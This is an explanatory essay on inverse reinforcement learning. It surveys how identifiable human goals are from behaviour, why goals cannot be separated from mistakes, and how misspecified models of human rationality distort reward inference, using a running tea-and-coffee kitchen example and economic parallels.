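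This appears in the table as moving reward between an action's possible outcomes. It also covers outcomes that never occur in the old environment, which can have any reward without affecting behaviour there. Potential shaping is safer because two reward functions that differ only by shaping have the same best policies whatever effects actions have, as long as γ stays the same.

Skalse and Abate measure disagreement on a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, to 1, the greatest possible disagreement. For all three behaviour models, whatever policy the observer has seen, there are two reward functions that fit it but have a disagreement of 1 in the new environment. This is true for any change in the environment's dynamics, however small. It is also true for any change in γ, unless the person's actions never affect what happens next.

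These are worst-case results, and some of the reward functions behind them are as odd as the one with −900 and 1,010. Skalse and Abate suggest that if people's reward functions are usually simple, an assistant might do better by looking for a simple one. That would rule out the odd ones, but it wouldn't solve the problem if two simple reward functions fitted the same behaviour and led to different choices in other situations. For example, the tea drinker's rewards are no simpler than the kettle enthusiast's.

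### Watching in more than one environment

Amin and Singh's remedy is to change the environment and watch the agent again. In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square labelled x. It may be that only x is rewarding, or that another square, y, has a smaller reward and the agent passes through it when doing so adds no steps. Moving the walls shows that the agent does value y. In another maze, it goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11. If each step of delay cuts a reward by a fifth, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or 21%, as much as x.

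They also give a procedure for an experimenter who can make actions do anything. It assumes that the agent acts perfectly and that rewards depend only on the state. First the experimenter pairs up the states and, in each state, lets the agent either stay or switch to the other state in its pair. Each pair eliminates one candidate for the best state, and a single experiment can test all the pairs, so each experiment eliminates about half the candidates. With 100 states, it takes about seven experiments to find the best state and about seven more to find the worst.

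In each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and otherwise to the best. The experimenter keeps halving the range of possible values of α to find where the agent switches. If the agent is indifferent at α = 0.3, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1. Seven rounds determine every state's value to within 0.01, so the whole reward function takes around 20 experiments.

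Amin and Singh agree that rebuilding a kitchen to order like that is unrealistic. In a second version, the experimenter can only add and remove walls in a maze of 100 squares. One square has a reward of 10, five have 1, and the rest have none. With a single maze, even the best of the many combinations of maze and settings they tried gave an estimate that was off by more than 5 on at least one square. They did better by choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. They prove that this strategy needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible one, by a logarithmic factor.

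Cao and colleagues need less experimental control, because they assume that the person's choices are partly random in the maximum-causal-entropy way. They start with a formula for every reward function that fits a given policy:

R(s, a) = λ × log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state)

Here λ, which the observer must know, is the weight of the bonus for randomness, and v can be any function that assigns a number to each state. Whichever v the observer picks is the person's value function under the resulting reward, meaning how good it is for them to be in each state, counting everything that follows. The policy gives no information about v, because it combines how rewarding an action is now with how good its consequences are.

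A second policy from the same reward function, under a different γ or in a different environment, can separate the two. In the example with five states and three actions, the two policies give 15 equations for 10 unknowns, which are the values of the five states in each setting. If the settings differ enough, the solution is unique except for a constant added to every reward.

In the three-state kitchen, the choice in the doorway depends on how much better the kettle route is than going straight to the table:

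gap = R(doorway to kettle) + γ × R(kettle to table) − R(doorway to table)

At γ = 0.9 the gap is 4 for both people, so they behave alike. At γ = 0.5 the kettle enthusiast's gap is still 4, but the tea drinker's drops to 0, so the tea drinker chooses each route half the time. An observer who measures gaps of 4 and 0 can subtract one equation from the other to get 0.4 × R(kettle to table) = 4. Sitting down with the tea is therefore worth 10, and the person is the tea drinker.

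In practice, the two settings have to differ enough that small measurement errors don't lead to large errors in the reward. If the second γ were 0.89, the observer would divide by 0.01 instead of 0.4, and an error of 0.1 in measuring the gap would put the reward wrong by 10, the entire worth of the tea. Cao and colleagues make the same point about their equations in general. The observer must also know both values of γ and be sure that the reward function is the same in both settings. It's hard to see how an assistant would find two people with identical tastes and different, known amounts of patience. Watching one person in two kitchens is more practical, if they want the same things in both.

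Amin and Singh, and a 2017 follow-up on repeated inverse reinforcement learning, recover the reward only up to an added constant and a change of units. Cao and colleagues also recover the units, because the amount of randomness in the behaviour sets the scale.

One environment can be enough if the observer knows more about the reward function, for example that it depends only on the state. Suppose also that every action has a single definite outcome. If a person can reach either of two states from the same place, their choice shows how much more they value one than the other. When a chain of such choices connects all the states, the observer can recover the whole reward function up to a constant. But if filling the kettle always leads to boiling it, and nothing else does, the observer could move reward from one step to the other, adjusting for the delay, and the person's behaviour would be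 the same.

A deadline can also help the observer. No later choices remain after the last step before it, so if the observer knows what the final state is worth, that step shows which actions the person finds more rewarding in themselves. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can identify the reward up to a constant by watching behaviour change as a known deadline approaches, if the reward stays the same throughout and the person's possible routes through the states are varied enough.

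### The same problem in economics

Economists need to predict how people will behave when a new tax or regulation changes their environment. Cao and colleagues trace this concern to Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when the conditions they face change. Past decisions are then a poor guide to behaviour under a new policy. This is a reason to estimate people's preferences instead, and a similar argument supports inverse reinforcement learning over imitation.

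Rawat and Rust give an example from Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax has varied so little that we can't tell from past records what Danes would do if it fell. In 2022 Gillingham and colleagues used car owners' behaviour under the high tax to estimate what they want, then simulated the market under other tax rates. Their model predicted that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax would make most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

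The method behind such forecasts is dynamic discrete choice, in which choices only look random because the observer can't see all the reasons for them. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about keeping their choices random for its own sake. In the economists' version, the bonus for randomness equals the average value of those hidden reasons. The equations are the same in both versions, so a single policy is consistent with the same reward functions. Economists may have even more to infer, since they often want to know people's patience and beliefs about the future as well as their preferences.

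The two fields differ more in why they want the answer. Rawat and Rust describe inverse reinforcement learning as mainly a way to train artificial agents from expert demonstrations. If an agent will do the same task in the same setting, any reward function that fits the demonstrations is good enough. That isn't true for economists forecasting the effects of a tax, because the tax changes the setting. Unless the data include enough variation of other kinds, such as differences in prices or in how long people have owned their cars, economists have to choose among the remaining reward functions by making assumptions about people's preferences. An assistant that moves from one home to another has the same problem.

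### Designing places that reveal goals

Even when behaviour is certain to reveal the goal eventually, it may do so too late for the assistant to help. Goal recognition design deals with this by changing the environment in advance so that people's goals show sooner. It starts from a known list of goals rather than every possible reward function.

The main measure in goal recognition design, worst-case distinctiveness, is the largest number of steps a person can take while still following an acceptable plan for more than one goal. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2015), in *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents*, give the example of an airport with one entrance and two gates, one for domestic flights and one for international flights. A passenger taking a shortest path can walk three steps before an observer can be sure which gate they want, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 3. A barrier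 that makes everyone turn left or right on entering reduces it to 0.

In the kitchen, making tea and making instant coffee might both begin with filling the kettle, boiling it and fetching a cup, which gives a worst-case distinctiveness of 3. If people had to put the teabag or coffee in the cup before touching the kettle, the two tasks would share only the step of fetching a cup, and the figure would be 1. Then adding separate cupboards for teacups and coffee mugs would reduce it to 0. People might not put up with such a kitchen, and the measure doesn't account for the annoyance.

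Keren and colleagues calculate the measure with an ordinary planning program. They invent two agents that start in the same place with different goals. Each action carries a penalty, which is very slightly smaller when the agents take the action together. The joint plan with the smallest total penalty keeps the agents together for as long as possible, and the number of steps before they part is the worst-case distinctiveness. With more than two goals, the program repeats this for every pair and takes the largest result. A search then looks for actions to remove from the environment that would reduce this number.

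The original 2014 method assumed that people always take a best route. The 2015 version allows each person a limited number of extra steps, because they may not know the place well. Raising the limit can never shorten the worst case, since it only adds to the routes a sensible person might take. The airport barrier stops working once passengers are allowed two extra steps, because they can then set off towards the wrong gate and turn back without exceeding the limit.

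## Can goals be told apart from mistakes?

So far the assistant has known how the person turns goals into actions, whether perfectly, with Boltzmann-rational errors or within a limit of two extra steps. In practice it has to work that out too. The coffee drinker from earlier still reaches every morning for the spot where the kettle has replaced the coffee machine. Anyone who knew about the move would say that this person wants coffee and is acting out of habit, but someone who wanted tea and never made mistakes would do the same.

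Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether an assistant could tell a person's goals from their mistakes using behaviour alone. As before, the assistant knows the environment and the person's whole policy, π. It only has to split π into a planner p and a reward function R for which p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the policy doesn't determine the split, and that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.

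### Any reward function fits any behaviour

The proof pairs any reward function with a planner that returns the person's actual policy whatever reward function it receives. The reward function could, for example, give the person 1 for flooding the kitchen and 0 for everything else. The pair would still correctly predict everything the person does, such as reaching for the kettle, so no amount of behaviour can rule out that the person wants to flood the kitchen.

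The same gap appears in Bayes' rule. To judge a reward function, the assistant needs the probability of the policy given that reward function, averaged over all the planners the person might have:

Pr(π | R) = Σ Pr(π | R, p) × Pr(p)

An AI assistant can't calculate how probable each possible goal is, given a person's behaviour, without Pr(p), a prior over planners, and behaviour doesn't supply one. Assuming that people are Boltzmann-rational with β = 2 gives one planner all the prior probability.

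Watching the person in more environments no longer helps if we don't know how well they plan. Amin and Singh could learn what an agent valued by moving the walls of a maze, but only because they knew that it always took the best route. Without that knowledge, different goals can still be paired with planners that produce the same route through the new maze.

Even if an assistant tries to play safe, a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues, which Armstrong and Mindermann borrow, limits how safe it can be. For any policy the assistant follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest regret possible. Suppose it has to serve tea or coffee, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1. If it always serves tea, its regret could be 2, the maximum, because tea may be worth −1 and coffee 1. Tossing a coin lowers the worst-case regret to 1, and no policy does better. The result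 covers every reward function, however odd, so it doesn't predict how well an assistant with some common sense would do.

The planner in the proof seems contrived, and Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate explanations like it. Here are all three, alongside the sensible explanation, for a single choice between the kettle and the coffee machine.

| Explanation | What the person values | How they choose | How an assistant would help |
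|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Coffee | By habit, they go to the old spot | Make coffee |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Nothing | They reach for the kettle whatever they value | Nothing would help or harm |
| Greedy planner | Reaching for the kettle (1, against 0 for the machine) | They take the action with the highest immediate reward | Leave them to it |
| Anti-greedy planner | Avoiding the kettle (−1, against 0 for the machine) | They take the action with the lowest immediate reward | Keep them away from the kettle |

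All four explanations predict the same reach. The same methods work for a whole lifetime of behaviour, by assigning a reward of 1, or −1, to whatever the person does in each situation. The person already does as well as possible under the indifferent and greedy explanations, but gets everything wrong under the anti-greedy one.

### Why simple explanations don't help

Scientists usually deal with contrived explanations by preferring simpler ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy takes a million bits. Any planner and reward function that fit the policy must together take almost that many bits, because running the planner on the reward function reproduces the policy. The degenerate explanations add only a few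 instructions to the policy, such as "pick the highest number", so no explanation can be much shorter than they are.

This much has been proved for any programming language that can express a handful of basic operations briefly. An explanation and its negation are also provably about equally complex. If we reverse the sign of the reward function and have the planner reverse it back, the person who wants coffee and habitually reaches for the old spot becomes someone who hates coffee, aims for the worst outcome and has the same habit. The change adds little more than two minus signs, and an assistant that accepted the negated explanation would work to keep coffee away from the person.

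Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. Their argument starts with how detailed a bias can be. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation has to give the size of that effect for each product and each person.

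Some of this detail may already be in the policy, so they also argue that deciding what counts as a mistake takes information beyond the policy. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. In several thousand years of thinking about rationality, nobody has found a simple way to separate goals from mistakes.

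The disagreements show that behaviour doesn't settle what counts as a mistake, but not how much more information would settle it. If a few bits were enough, the sensible explanation would be nearly as short as the degenerate ones, and a preference for simplicity would barely help the assistant choose between them. If the conjecture is true, that preference favours the wrong explanations.

Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves the degenerate explanations among the simplest. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone favours a reward of zero, and limiting that of the planner alone favours the greedy planner. Requiring the reward function and planner to be about equally complex would exclude all three explanations in the table, but it would still allow one that divides the situations into two groups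 and uses the indifferent planner in one and the greedy planner in the other.

### An accurate model is not enough

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a similar worry in 2015 without the mathematics. Christiano described an "easy goal inference problem", in which an assistant has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Despite the name, Christiano thought the problem was wide open.

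Even a perfectly accurate model of a person's behaviour only lets the assistant copy that person, mistakes included. To do better than the person, the assistant has to know which parts of their behaviour are mistakes, and making the model more accurate doesn't identify them. Christiano therefore calls the model of errors "the main affair", and doubts that writing one is any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour.

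Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks in which people are nearly rational and a simple model of their errors is about right. Driving from one place to another is such a task, which may be why inverse reinforcement learning worked so well for Google Maps, but designing a city or running a company is not.

The problem gets harder when a system can change the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative adverts, then infers from their purchases that they like the product. The adverts may have given the buyers a new taste that they are acting on rationally, or may have overridden their existing tastes. Both explanations fit the behaviour, because a person's policy includes what they do after seeing an advert.

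### Revealed preference and its critics

Economists had a version of this argument decades earlier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the revealed preference approach holds that a person finds X at least as good as Y if they choose X from a set of options that also contains Y. Economists originally hoped this would let them do without mental states altogether. They use conditions such as the weak axiom to check that a person's choices are consistent. Under this axiom, someone who chooses X when Y is available shouldn't choose Y and reject X from another set that contains both.

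The encyclopedia describes a guest who breaks this rule for good reason. When a friend offers tea, the guest stays instead of going home. On the next visit the friend offers tea or cocaine, and the guest leaves in a hurry. The guest has reversed the choice between tea and going home, but hardly anyone would call that a mistake. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1993) concludes that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives or values.

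Sen had already objected in 1977 that economists expect a single preference ordering to represent too much: a person's interests, their welfare, their idea of what should be done and their actual choices (reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006). People also act on commitments, such as promises and moral rules, which can make them worse off. The person who makes tea every afternoon may do it because they promised to have a cup with a neighbour.

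*What is the general Welfare?* (Manski, 2025) gives a newer example. A rational person whose choices have a negligible effect on everybody else chooses as if they cared only about themselves, even if they care a great deal about equality. Their concern for equality would show only if they set policy.

Defenders of revealed preference consider Sen's objections harmless, because the theory never denied that people have motives, as Hédoin (2016) reports in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*. That defence works for an economist who only wants to summarise or predict choices, but an assistant needs to know what would be good for the person. The economists Bernheim and Rangel define welfare directly in terms of choice, which avoids the search for hidden objectives. An assistant that did the same would need a separate reason to disregard the coffee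 drinker's reach for the kettle.

Kőszegi and Rabin argue in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* that even if people were perfectly rational, their choices wouldn't be enough to infer their welfare. Suppose someone always shares with others when they can. They may enjoy sharing, or they may share to avoid guilt, in which case they would be happier without the opportunity. Their choices are the same either way, because the option to share is there every time they choose. An assistant deciding whether to create such opportunities would need to know which reason applies.

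### Catching a mistake

In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) argue that economists can still learn a lot from choices if they add assumptions that few people would dispute. In their method, economists first use bets to find out what a person believes, then compare those beliefs with the real probabilities. If the two differ, the economists look for a theory of the mistake that also explains the person's behaviour in other settings.

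Suppose a fair coin has come up heads six times in a row, and someone can bet on the next flip. A correct bet on heads wins $1 with probability 0.55, and a correct bet on tails wins $1 with probability 0.45. The person bets on tails. If they like money and don't care about the coin itself, they must think tails is more likely, which is the gambler's fallacy.

An observer who knows that the person expects tails can work out other preferences. If the person now asks for blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads, they probably prefer blueberries. An observer who assumed the person's beliefs were correct would think the person saw both outcomes as equally likely, and would learn nothing about which berry they prefer.

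A taste for betting against streaks would also explain the same choices, as the proof about planners guarantees. Kőszegi and Rabin reject this explanation because the taste is strange and the gambler's fallacy explains more of what people do. Their method needs an assumption about money and a judgment about which theory is more plausible, but it doesn't need a complete model of human error.

Researchers have found real mistakes in a similar way. In a 2002 experiment, experienced heroin users said how much they would pay to receive a dose of a heroin substitute at a set time in the future. Users who answered while satiated offered less than those who answered while craving. Both groups were choosing for the same future situation, so at least one was misjudging it.

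Recognising a mistake doesn't always reveal the goal, however. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who plans to give birth without anaesthetic, then asks for it during labour. She was wrong about what she would do. Perhaps she couldn't imagine the pain in advance, in which case it would be better to respect her later choice. Or perhaps she still wants a natural birth but can't hold out, in which case it would be better to keep her to the plan. An assistant that recognised her mistake but chose the wrong explanation for it would do the opposite of what she wanted. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest looking for other behaviour that the two explanations predict differently.

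### What people assume about one another

People judge each other's goals all the time and often agree, so the problem can't be hopeless. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and point out that their proof applies to human observers too. People must therefore share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Most people would assume, for example, that nobody in the kitchen wants a flood. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative assumptions" and say observation alone can't supply them.

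This is good evidence that workable assumptions exist, but weaker evidence that people's judgments are right, since observers who share a false assumption will also agree with each other. Asking the person still requires assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an answer can count either as a report on the person's own mind or as one more piece of behaviour, which other motives such as privacy or status may influence. To treat "I want coffee" as evidence of wanting coffee, the assistant has to assume that people usually know what they want and say so. That assumption is much easier to accept than a formula for all their errors.

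Another reply is that Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their claim is false in some languages. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible explanation and every other explanation is enormously long, but they would need to know the sensible explanation already. A language with short words for hunger, habit and regret would be less blatant and might work, but its designer would still have built the normative assumptions into the vocabulary.

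The most promising reply is that the assumptions can be weak. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves see many possible assumptions between simplicity alone and Boltzmann-rational behaviour. Shah and colleagues explored some of these in 2019 by trying to learn the planner from data.

### A limit on mistakes instead of a model of them

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) makes a different weak assumption. It limits how much reward a person's errors can lose, without specifying how the person errs. Each demonstrator has a declared bound ε, and the method discards every reward function under which that demonstrator would lose more than ε compared with the best policy. The reward functions not discarded for any demonstrator form the feasible reward set.

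Suppose the rewards for tea and coffee can't be negative and add up to 1. One person has tea on eight mornings in ten, and is declared to lose at most 0.1 per morning on average compared with always having the better drink. If coffee were better by some amount g, they would lose 0.8g on average, so g is at most 0.125. If tea were better by g, they would lose 0.2g, so g is at most 0.5. A second person with the same tastes always has tea and is declared to lose at most 0.05, so coffee can be better by at most 0.05. An assistant that serves tea therefore loses at most 0.05 per morning under any reward function that fits both people's behaviour and bounds.

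The assistant didn't need β for this, and the bounds ruled out the possibility that the two people hate tea and always choose badly. The bounds didn't rule out indifference, which fits any behaviour. Kim and colleagues recognise that such reward functions remain, and add further criteria for choosing among the remaining ones.

More demonstrators can only shrink the set. Kim and colleagues prove that it converges to the reward functions under which the truly best policy is best, if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to that policy and their bounds are small. It can also converge when no demonstrator is close to the best policy, provided each badly wrong reward function is excluded by at least one demonstrator's bound. On some data sets where their guarantee becomes arbitrarily tight, two standard methods keep making an error of a fixed size. One is maximum-entropy IRL with a separate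 error rate for each person.

All of this depends on the declared bounds being true. The coffee drinker with the old habit could be losing as much as 1 in reward every morning. If they are, and somebody declares a bound of 0.1 for them, the method discards the true reward function, and no later demonstration can bring it back. Setting a true bound also requires knowing something about what the person wants, because that determines how much reward their errors lose. The bound is therefore a normative assumption too, though it covers habits, slips and misunderstandings alike.

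### Known goals, unknown beliefs

Some mistakes come from false beliefs. Someone who puts salt in their tea may like it that way, or may think the salt is sugar. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show how much uncertainty an agent's beliefs can cause even when its goal is known. They consider an agent that always does what it believes is best. An observer sees its decisions and how well they turn out, in a setting where the agent is right about the effects of its decisions. They ask which decisions the observer can rule out in a new setting.

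In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Each patient's blood pressure is at one of two levels. Among the 40% of patients so far who were at one of these levels, everyone who got B did well, compared with half of those who got A. The next patients all take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at that level, so B looks like the obvious choice.

But the AI has never seen the other 60% of patients at that level, and it could believe anything about how they would respond. The 40% it has seen give B an advantage of 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. The other 60% could raise or lower that by as much as 0.6. The AI may therefore believe that B is up to 0.8 better or up to 0.4 worse, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues support this with two complete models of the patients that both fit everything observed so far but lead to opposite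 treatments.

Watching the agent in several relevant settings narrows the range. But if the agent knows that something has changed and not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the earlier data showed.

The same happens if the observer doesn't know the agent's goal, unless they assume some link between the outcome they measure and the one the agent cares about. Suppose that whenever the measured outcome is good, the AI also regards it as good at least 90% of the time. The AI may then believe that B is better by up to 0.82 or worse by up to 0.64. With no link, the range runs from −1 to 1. Bellot and colleagues write about AI systems, but their argument applies to anything that acts as if it had a model of causes and effects, including a person in an unfamiliar kitchen.

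Researchers can at least examine an AI system's internal activity. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model on moving through simple mazes to a goal square. Some mazes contained a key that opened nothing. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. It may have had some attraction to keys, or it may have misjudged what this one was for. From the model's internal activity, the researchers recovered a rough map of the maze, including the model's estimates of its own position and the goal's. Comparing moves with such a map can help show whether a bad move came from a false belief.

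Armstrong and Mindermann imagine doing the same for a person. Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. The reward functions for these two goals are exact opposites in this situation. Reading her reasoning would show which goal she has, but only to someone who already knew what each part of it stood for.

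## How much damage does a wrong model of human rationality do?

An assistant can't learn from behaviour alone how a person's goals produce that behaviour, so it has to assume a model, and no simple formula describes real people exactly. A slightly wrong model often leads the assistant to infer a slightly wrong goal, but in some cases it leads the assistant to infer the opposite of what the person wants.

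Suppose a person reaches for the kettle first on 90% of mornings and for the coffee machine on the other 10%, purely out of habit. They would do the same whichever drink they preferred, so watching them gives no evidence of which one that is. An assistant that knew about the habit would leave the probability that they prefer tea at 0.5, however long it watched.

An assistant that assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 2 multiplies the odds that the person prefers tea by e², about 7.4, each time they reach for the kettle, and divides the odds by the same number each time they reach for the coffee machine. In ten typical mornings, the person reaches for the kettle nine times and the machine once, which raises even odds to e¹⁶, or about nine million to one. After twenty mornings the odds are about 80 trillion to one, so if the person prefers coffee, the assistant is almost certain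 of the wrong preference.

### Why more data makes it worse

More observations average out chance events, such as a run of slips in the first week, but they don't correct a wrong model. As the data accumulate, Bayes' rule gives more probability to whichever goal on the list best predicts the person's actions, even if the person has a different reason for acting that way. Here the model predicts that someone who wants tea will reach for the kettle 88% of the time, and someone who wants coffee 12% of the time. The person actually reaches for it 90% of the time, so the inference settles on tea.

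The usual measure of such a mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each action, it takes the logarithm of the ratio of its real probability to its predicted one, then averages over the person's actions. The real behaviour has a divergence of 0.002 from the prediction for tea and 1.6 from the prediction for coffee. On an average morning, the logarithm of the odds of tea rises by the difference, 1.6.

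Checking the predictions against the behaviour wouldn't reveal the mistake, because an assistant that could also estimate β would settle on about 2.2, and at that value someone who wants tea reaches for the kettle 90% of the time. Treating the habit as a possible explanation from the start would help. If the assistant gave the habit a prior probability of 1%, then after ten mornings it would put the chance that the person wants coffee at about 1% instead of one in nine million, and watching for longer wouldn't lower it.

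*Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) gives a similar calculation for someone who procrastinates. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Doing the work has a utility of −1 for her, and finishing brings a reward that the assistant has to infer. Finishing early is slightly better, so a rational person would do the work on the first day or never. Alice cares about the task but leaves it until the last day.

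After six days, an assistant that assumes Alice is rational apart from random errors is very confident that the task isn't worth the effort to her. When she finally does the work, the assistant attributes the whole sequence to random error, and its estimate returns to roughly where it began. Steinhardt and Evans also tried a model that allows for people who give too much weight to the near future. With that model, the assistant never becomes confident that Alice doesn't care about the task.

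Longer plans make such errors harder to catch. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on day 100. A system that assumes the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A system that correctly identifies the goal could predict all 100, but it would score lower if it made two mistakes about the details. The way someone works might reveal what the work is for, but Steinhardt and Evans note that simple models have sometimes predicted better than models that included the real mechanism. For example, language models that ignored the tree structure of grammar have predicted the next word better than those that used it.

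### Which errors a model can tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which errors the standard behaviour models can tolerate. They assume unlimited data, so the assistant knows the person's whole policy, p(R). It has a behaviour model f in place of the true planner p, and settles on some reward function R′ that would produce the same policy under f:

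f(R′) = p(R)

The assistant's model is robust to the person's actual planner if, whatever the person's true reward function R is, every reward function R′ that matches their behaviour under the model is equivalent to R. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires R and R′ to have the same best policies, and the stricter one requires them to rank all policies the same way. The definition also requires that the assistant would infer an equivalent reward function if its model were right, and that the person never behaves in a way the model rules out.

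| Behaviour model | Other planners for which the assistant still finds the best policies | Other planners for which it still finds the order of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Boltzmann-rational with a different β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | Maximum causal entropy with a different weight on randomness |

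The Boltzmann-rational model does well on the weaker standard because the assistant can identify the best action as the most frequent one. In a 2025 summary of *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse gives the example of an agent that usually takes the best action and otherwise picks at random. Suppose such a person has tea 90% of the time, and coffee and juice 5% of the time each. A Boltzmann-rational assistant correctly infers that tea is best. It also infers that coffee and juice are equally good, though the person may love coffee and hate juice, which would matter if there were no tea.

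A wrong value for the rationality parameter β only rescales the inferred rewards. If an assistant assumes β = 1 when the true value is 2, it will infer differences in reward that are twice their true size. But when data is limited, β also affects how sure the assistant is of its inferences.

The optimal model fails because perfect behaviour shows only which actions are best, so any error about which actions those are changes the inferred preferences. If someone who prefers tea has coffee by mistake one morning in a hundred, an assistant using this model has to conclude that they like both equally. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, an error may affect only how much better the best action seems, which doesn't change the choice of the best policy.

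None of these guarantees covers a coffee drinker with the kettle habit, because their best action isn't their most frequent one. Switching to another wrong model wouldn't help. Skalse and Abate prove that if even an assistant with the right model couldn't tell from the behaviour what the person wants, no wrong model can be robust to that behaviour. The habit produces the same behaviour in tea drinkers and coffee drinkers, so the best an assistant can do is stay unsure which drink the person prefers.

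### Small errors about patience or the environment

None of the three models can tolerate an error in the discount rate, γ, or in the assumed effects of actions. Suppose the kettle has a faulty switch. It boils 90% of the time, but the assistant thinks the figure is 89%. A boiling kettle is worth 10 to the person and a failed one 0, so pressing the switch is worth 9. The assistant infers this value correctly from the person's behaviour and looks for rewards that would explain it:

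0.89 × R(boils) + 0.11 × R(fails) = 9

One solution is a reward of 10.1 for boiling and 0 for failing, which is nearly right. Another is −100 for boiling and about 891 for failing. Both fit the person's behaviour equally well under the assistant's model. But the switch actually works 90% of the time, so under the second pair pressing it is worth −0.9. If the assistant had settled on that pair and then learned the switch's true reliability, it would try to keep the person away from the kettle.

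The difference between the two rewards multiplies the assistant's error of one percentage point. That difference is 991 here but could be any size, so a smaller error can do just as much damage if the difference is larger. An error in γ works the same way, as the rewards of −900 and 1,010 for the kettle route showed.

Skalse and Abate prove that this affects every behaviour model in which shifting reward in these ways leaves behaviour unchanged, as long as actions influence what happens next. Skalse expects the result to hold, at least approximately, for most other reasonable models, including those learned from data. In practice, we can't know γ exactly, because studies of how steeply people discount the future give a wide range of estimates. Evidence also suggests that people don't discount at a constant rate, and Skalse and Abate leave open whether a similar result holds for models that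 allow for this.

The 2023 definition treats two reward functions as either equivalent or not, so these failures could in principle have been tiny. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that they need not be. They use the scale of disagreement from 0 to 1 described earlier. To place two reward functions on it, they first shift reward between steps and outcomes, without changing the order of the policies, until the numbers are as small as possible. They then rescale each reward function to length 1 and take half the distance between the two. A low score guarantees a low regret:

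regret ≤ U × (value of best policy − value of worst policy) × disagreement

Skalse and Abate find that if a model is wrong by any amount about the discount factor γ or the effects of actions, nothing guarantees that the disagreement between the inferred and true reward functions will be below 0.5. Almost all pairs of reward functions score close to 0.5, so a guarantee of 0.5 is nearly useless.

A slight error in the policy itself can do even more harm. Suppose one person values tea 0.01 more than coffee, and another values coffee 0.01 more than tea. At β = 2, the first chooses tea 50.5% of the time and the second 49.5%. Their preferences are opposite, so the disagreement is 1, but a bias of one percentage point would make one look like the other. Even with no bias, the assistant would need around 40,000 observations to be fairly sure which person it was watching. Skalse and Abate prove that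 every model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward has this sensitivity to small errors.

Confusing the two people in that example makes them lose only 0.01, but it counts as a total failure because the scale measures the loss as a share of the most the person could lose. Skalse and Abate accept that people are unlikely to be so close to indifferent about everything. They also show that requiring the rewards to be large doesn't remove the problem. For example, adding 100 to the value of both drinks makes the rewards large but leaves the person just as close to indifferent.

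### When better models lead to better estimates

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, start with an equally bleak result but reach a more hopeful conclusion. They describe the reward function by one or more numbers, θ, and assume the assistant picks the θ that makes the observed actions most likely. They then ask how far this estimate can be from the true θ when the model's predictions are close to the person's real behaviour.

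In the paper's example, a person sets a dial anywhere from 0 to 1. A parameter θ describes which settings they like, from low ones when θ is near 0 to high ones when it is near 1. The assistant sees the person turn the dial all the way to 1 and infers that θ is near 1. But people with θ near 0 might have a quirk that the assistant's model leaves out: the formula for their behaviour multiplies the weight of each setting in a tiny interval around 1 by a billion. If the interval is narrow enough, the assistant's model is almost exactly right about everybody, yet its estimate of θ is as wrong as it could be.

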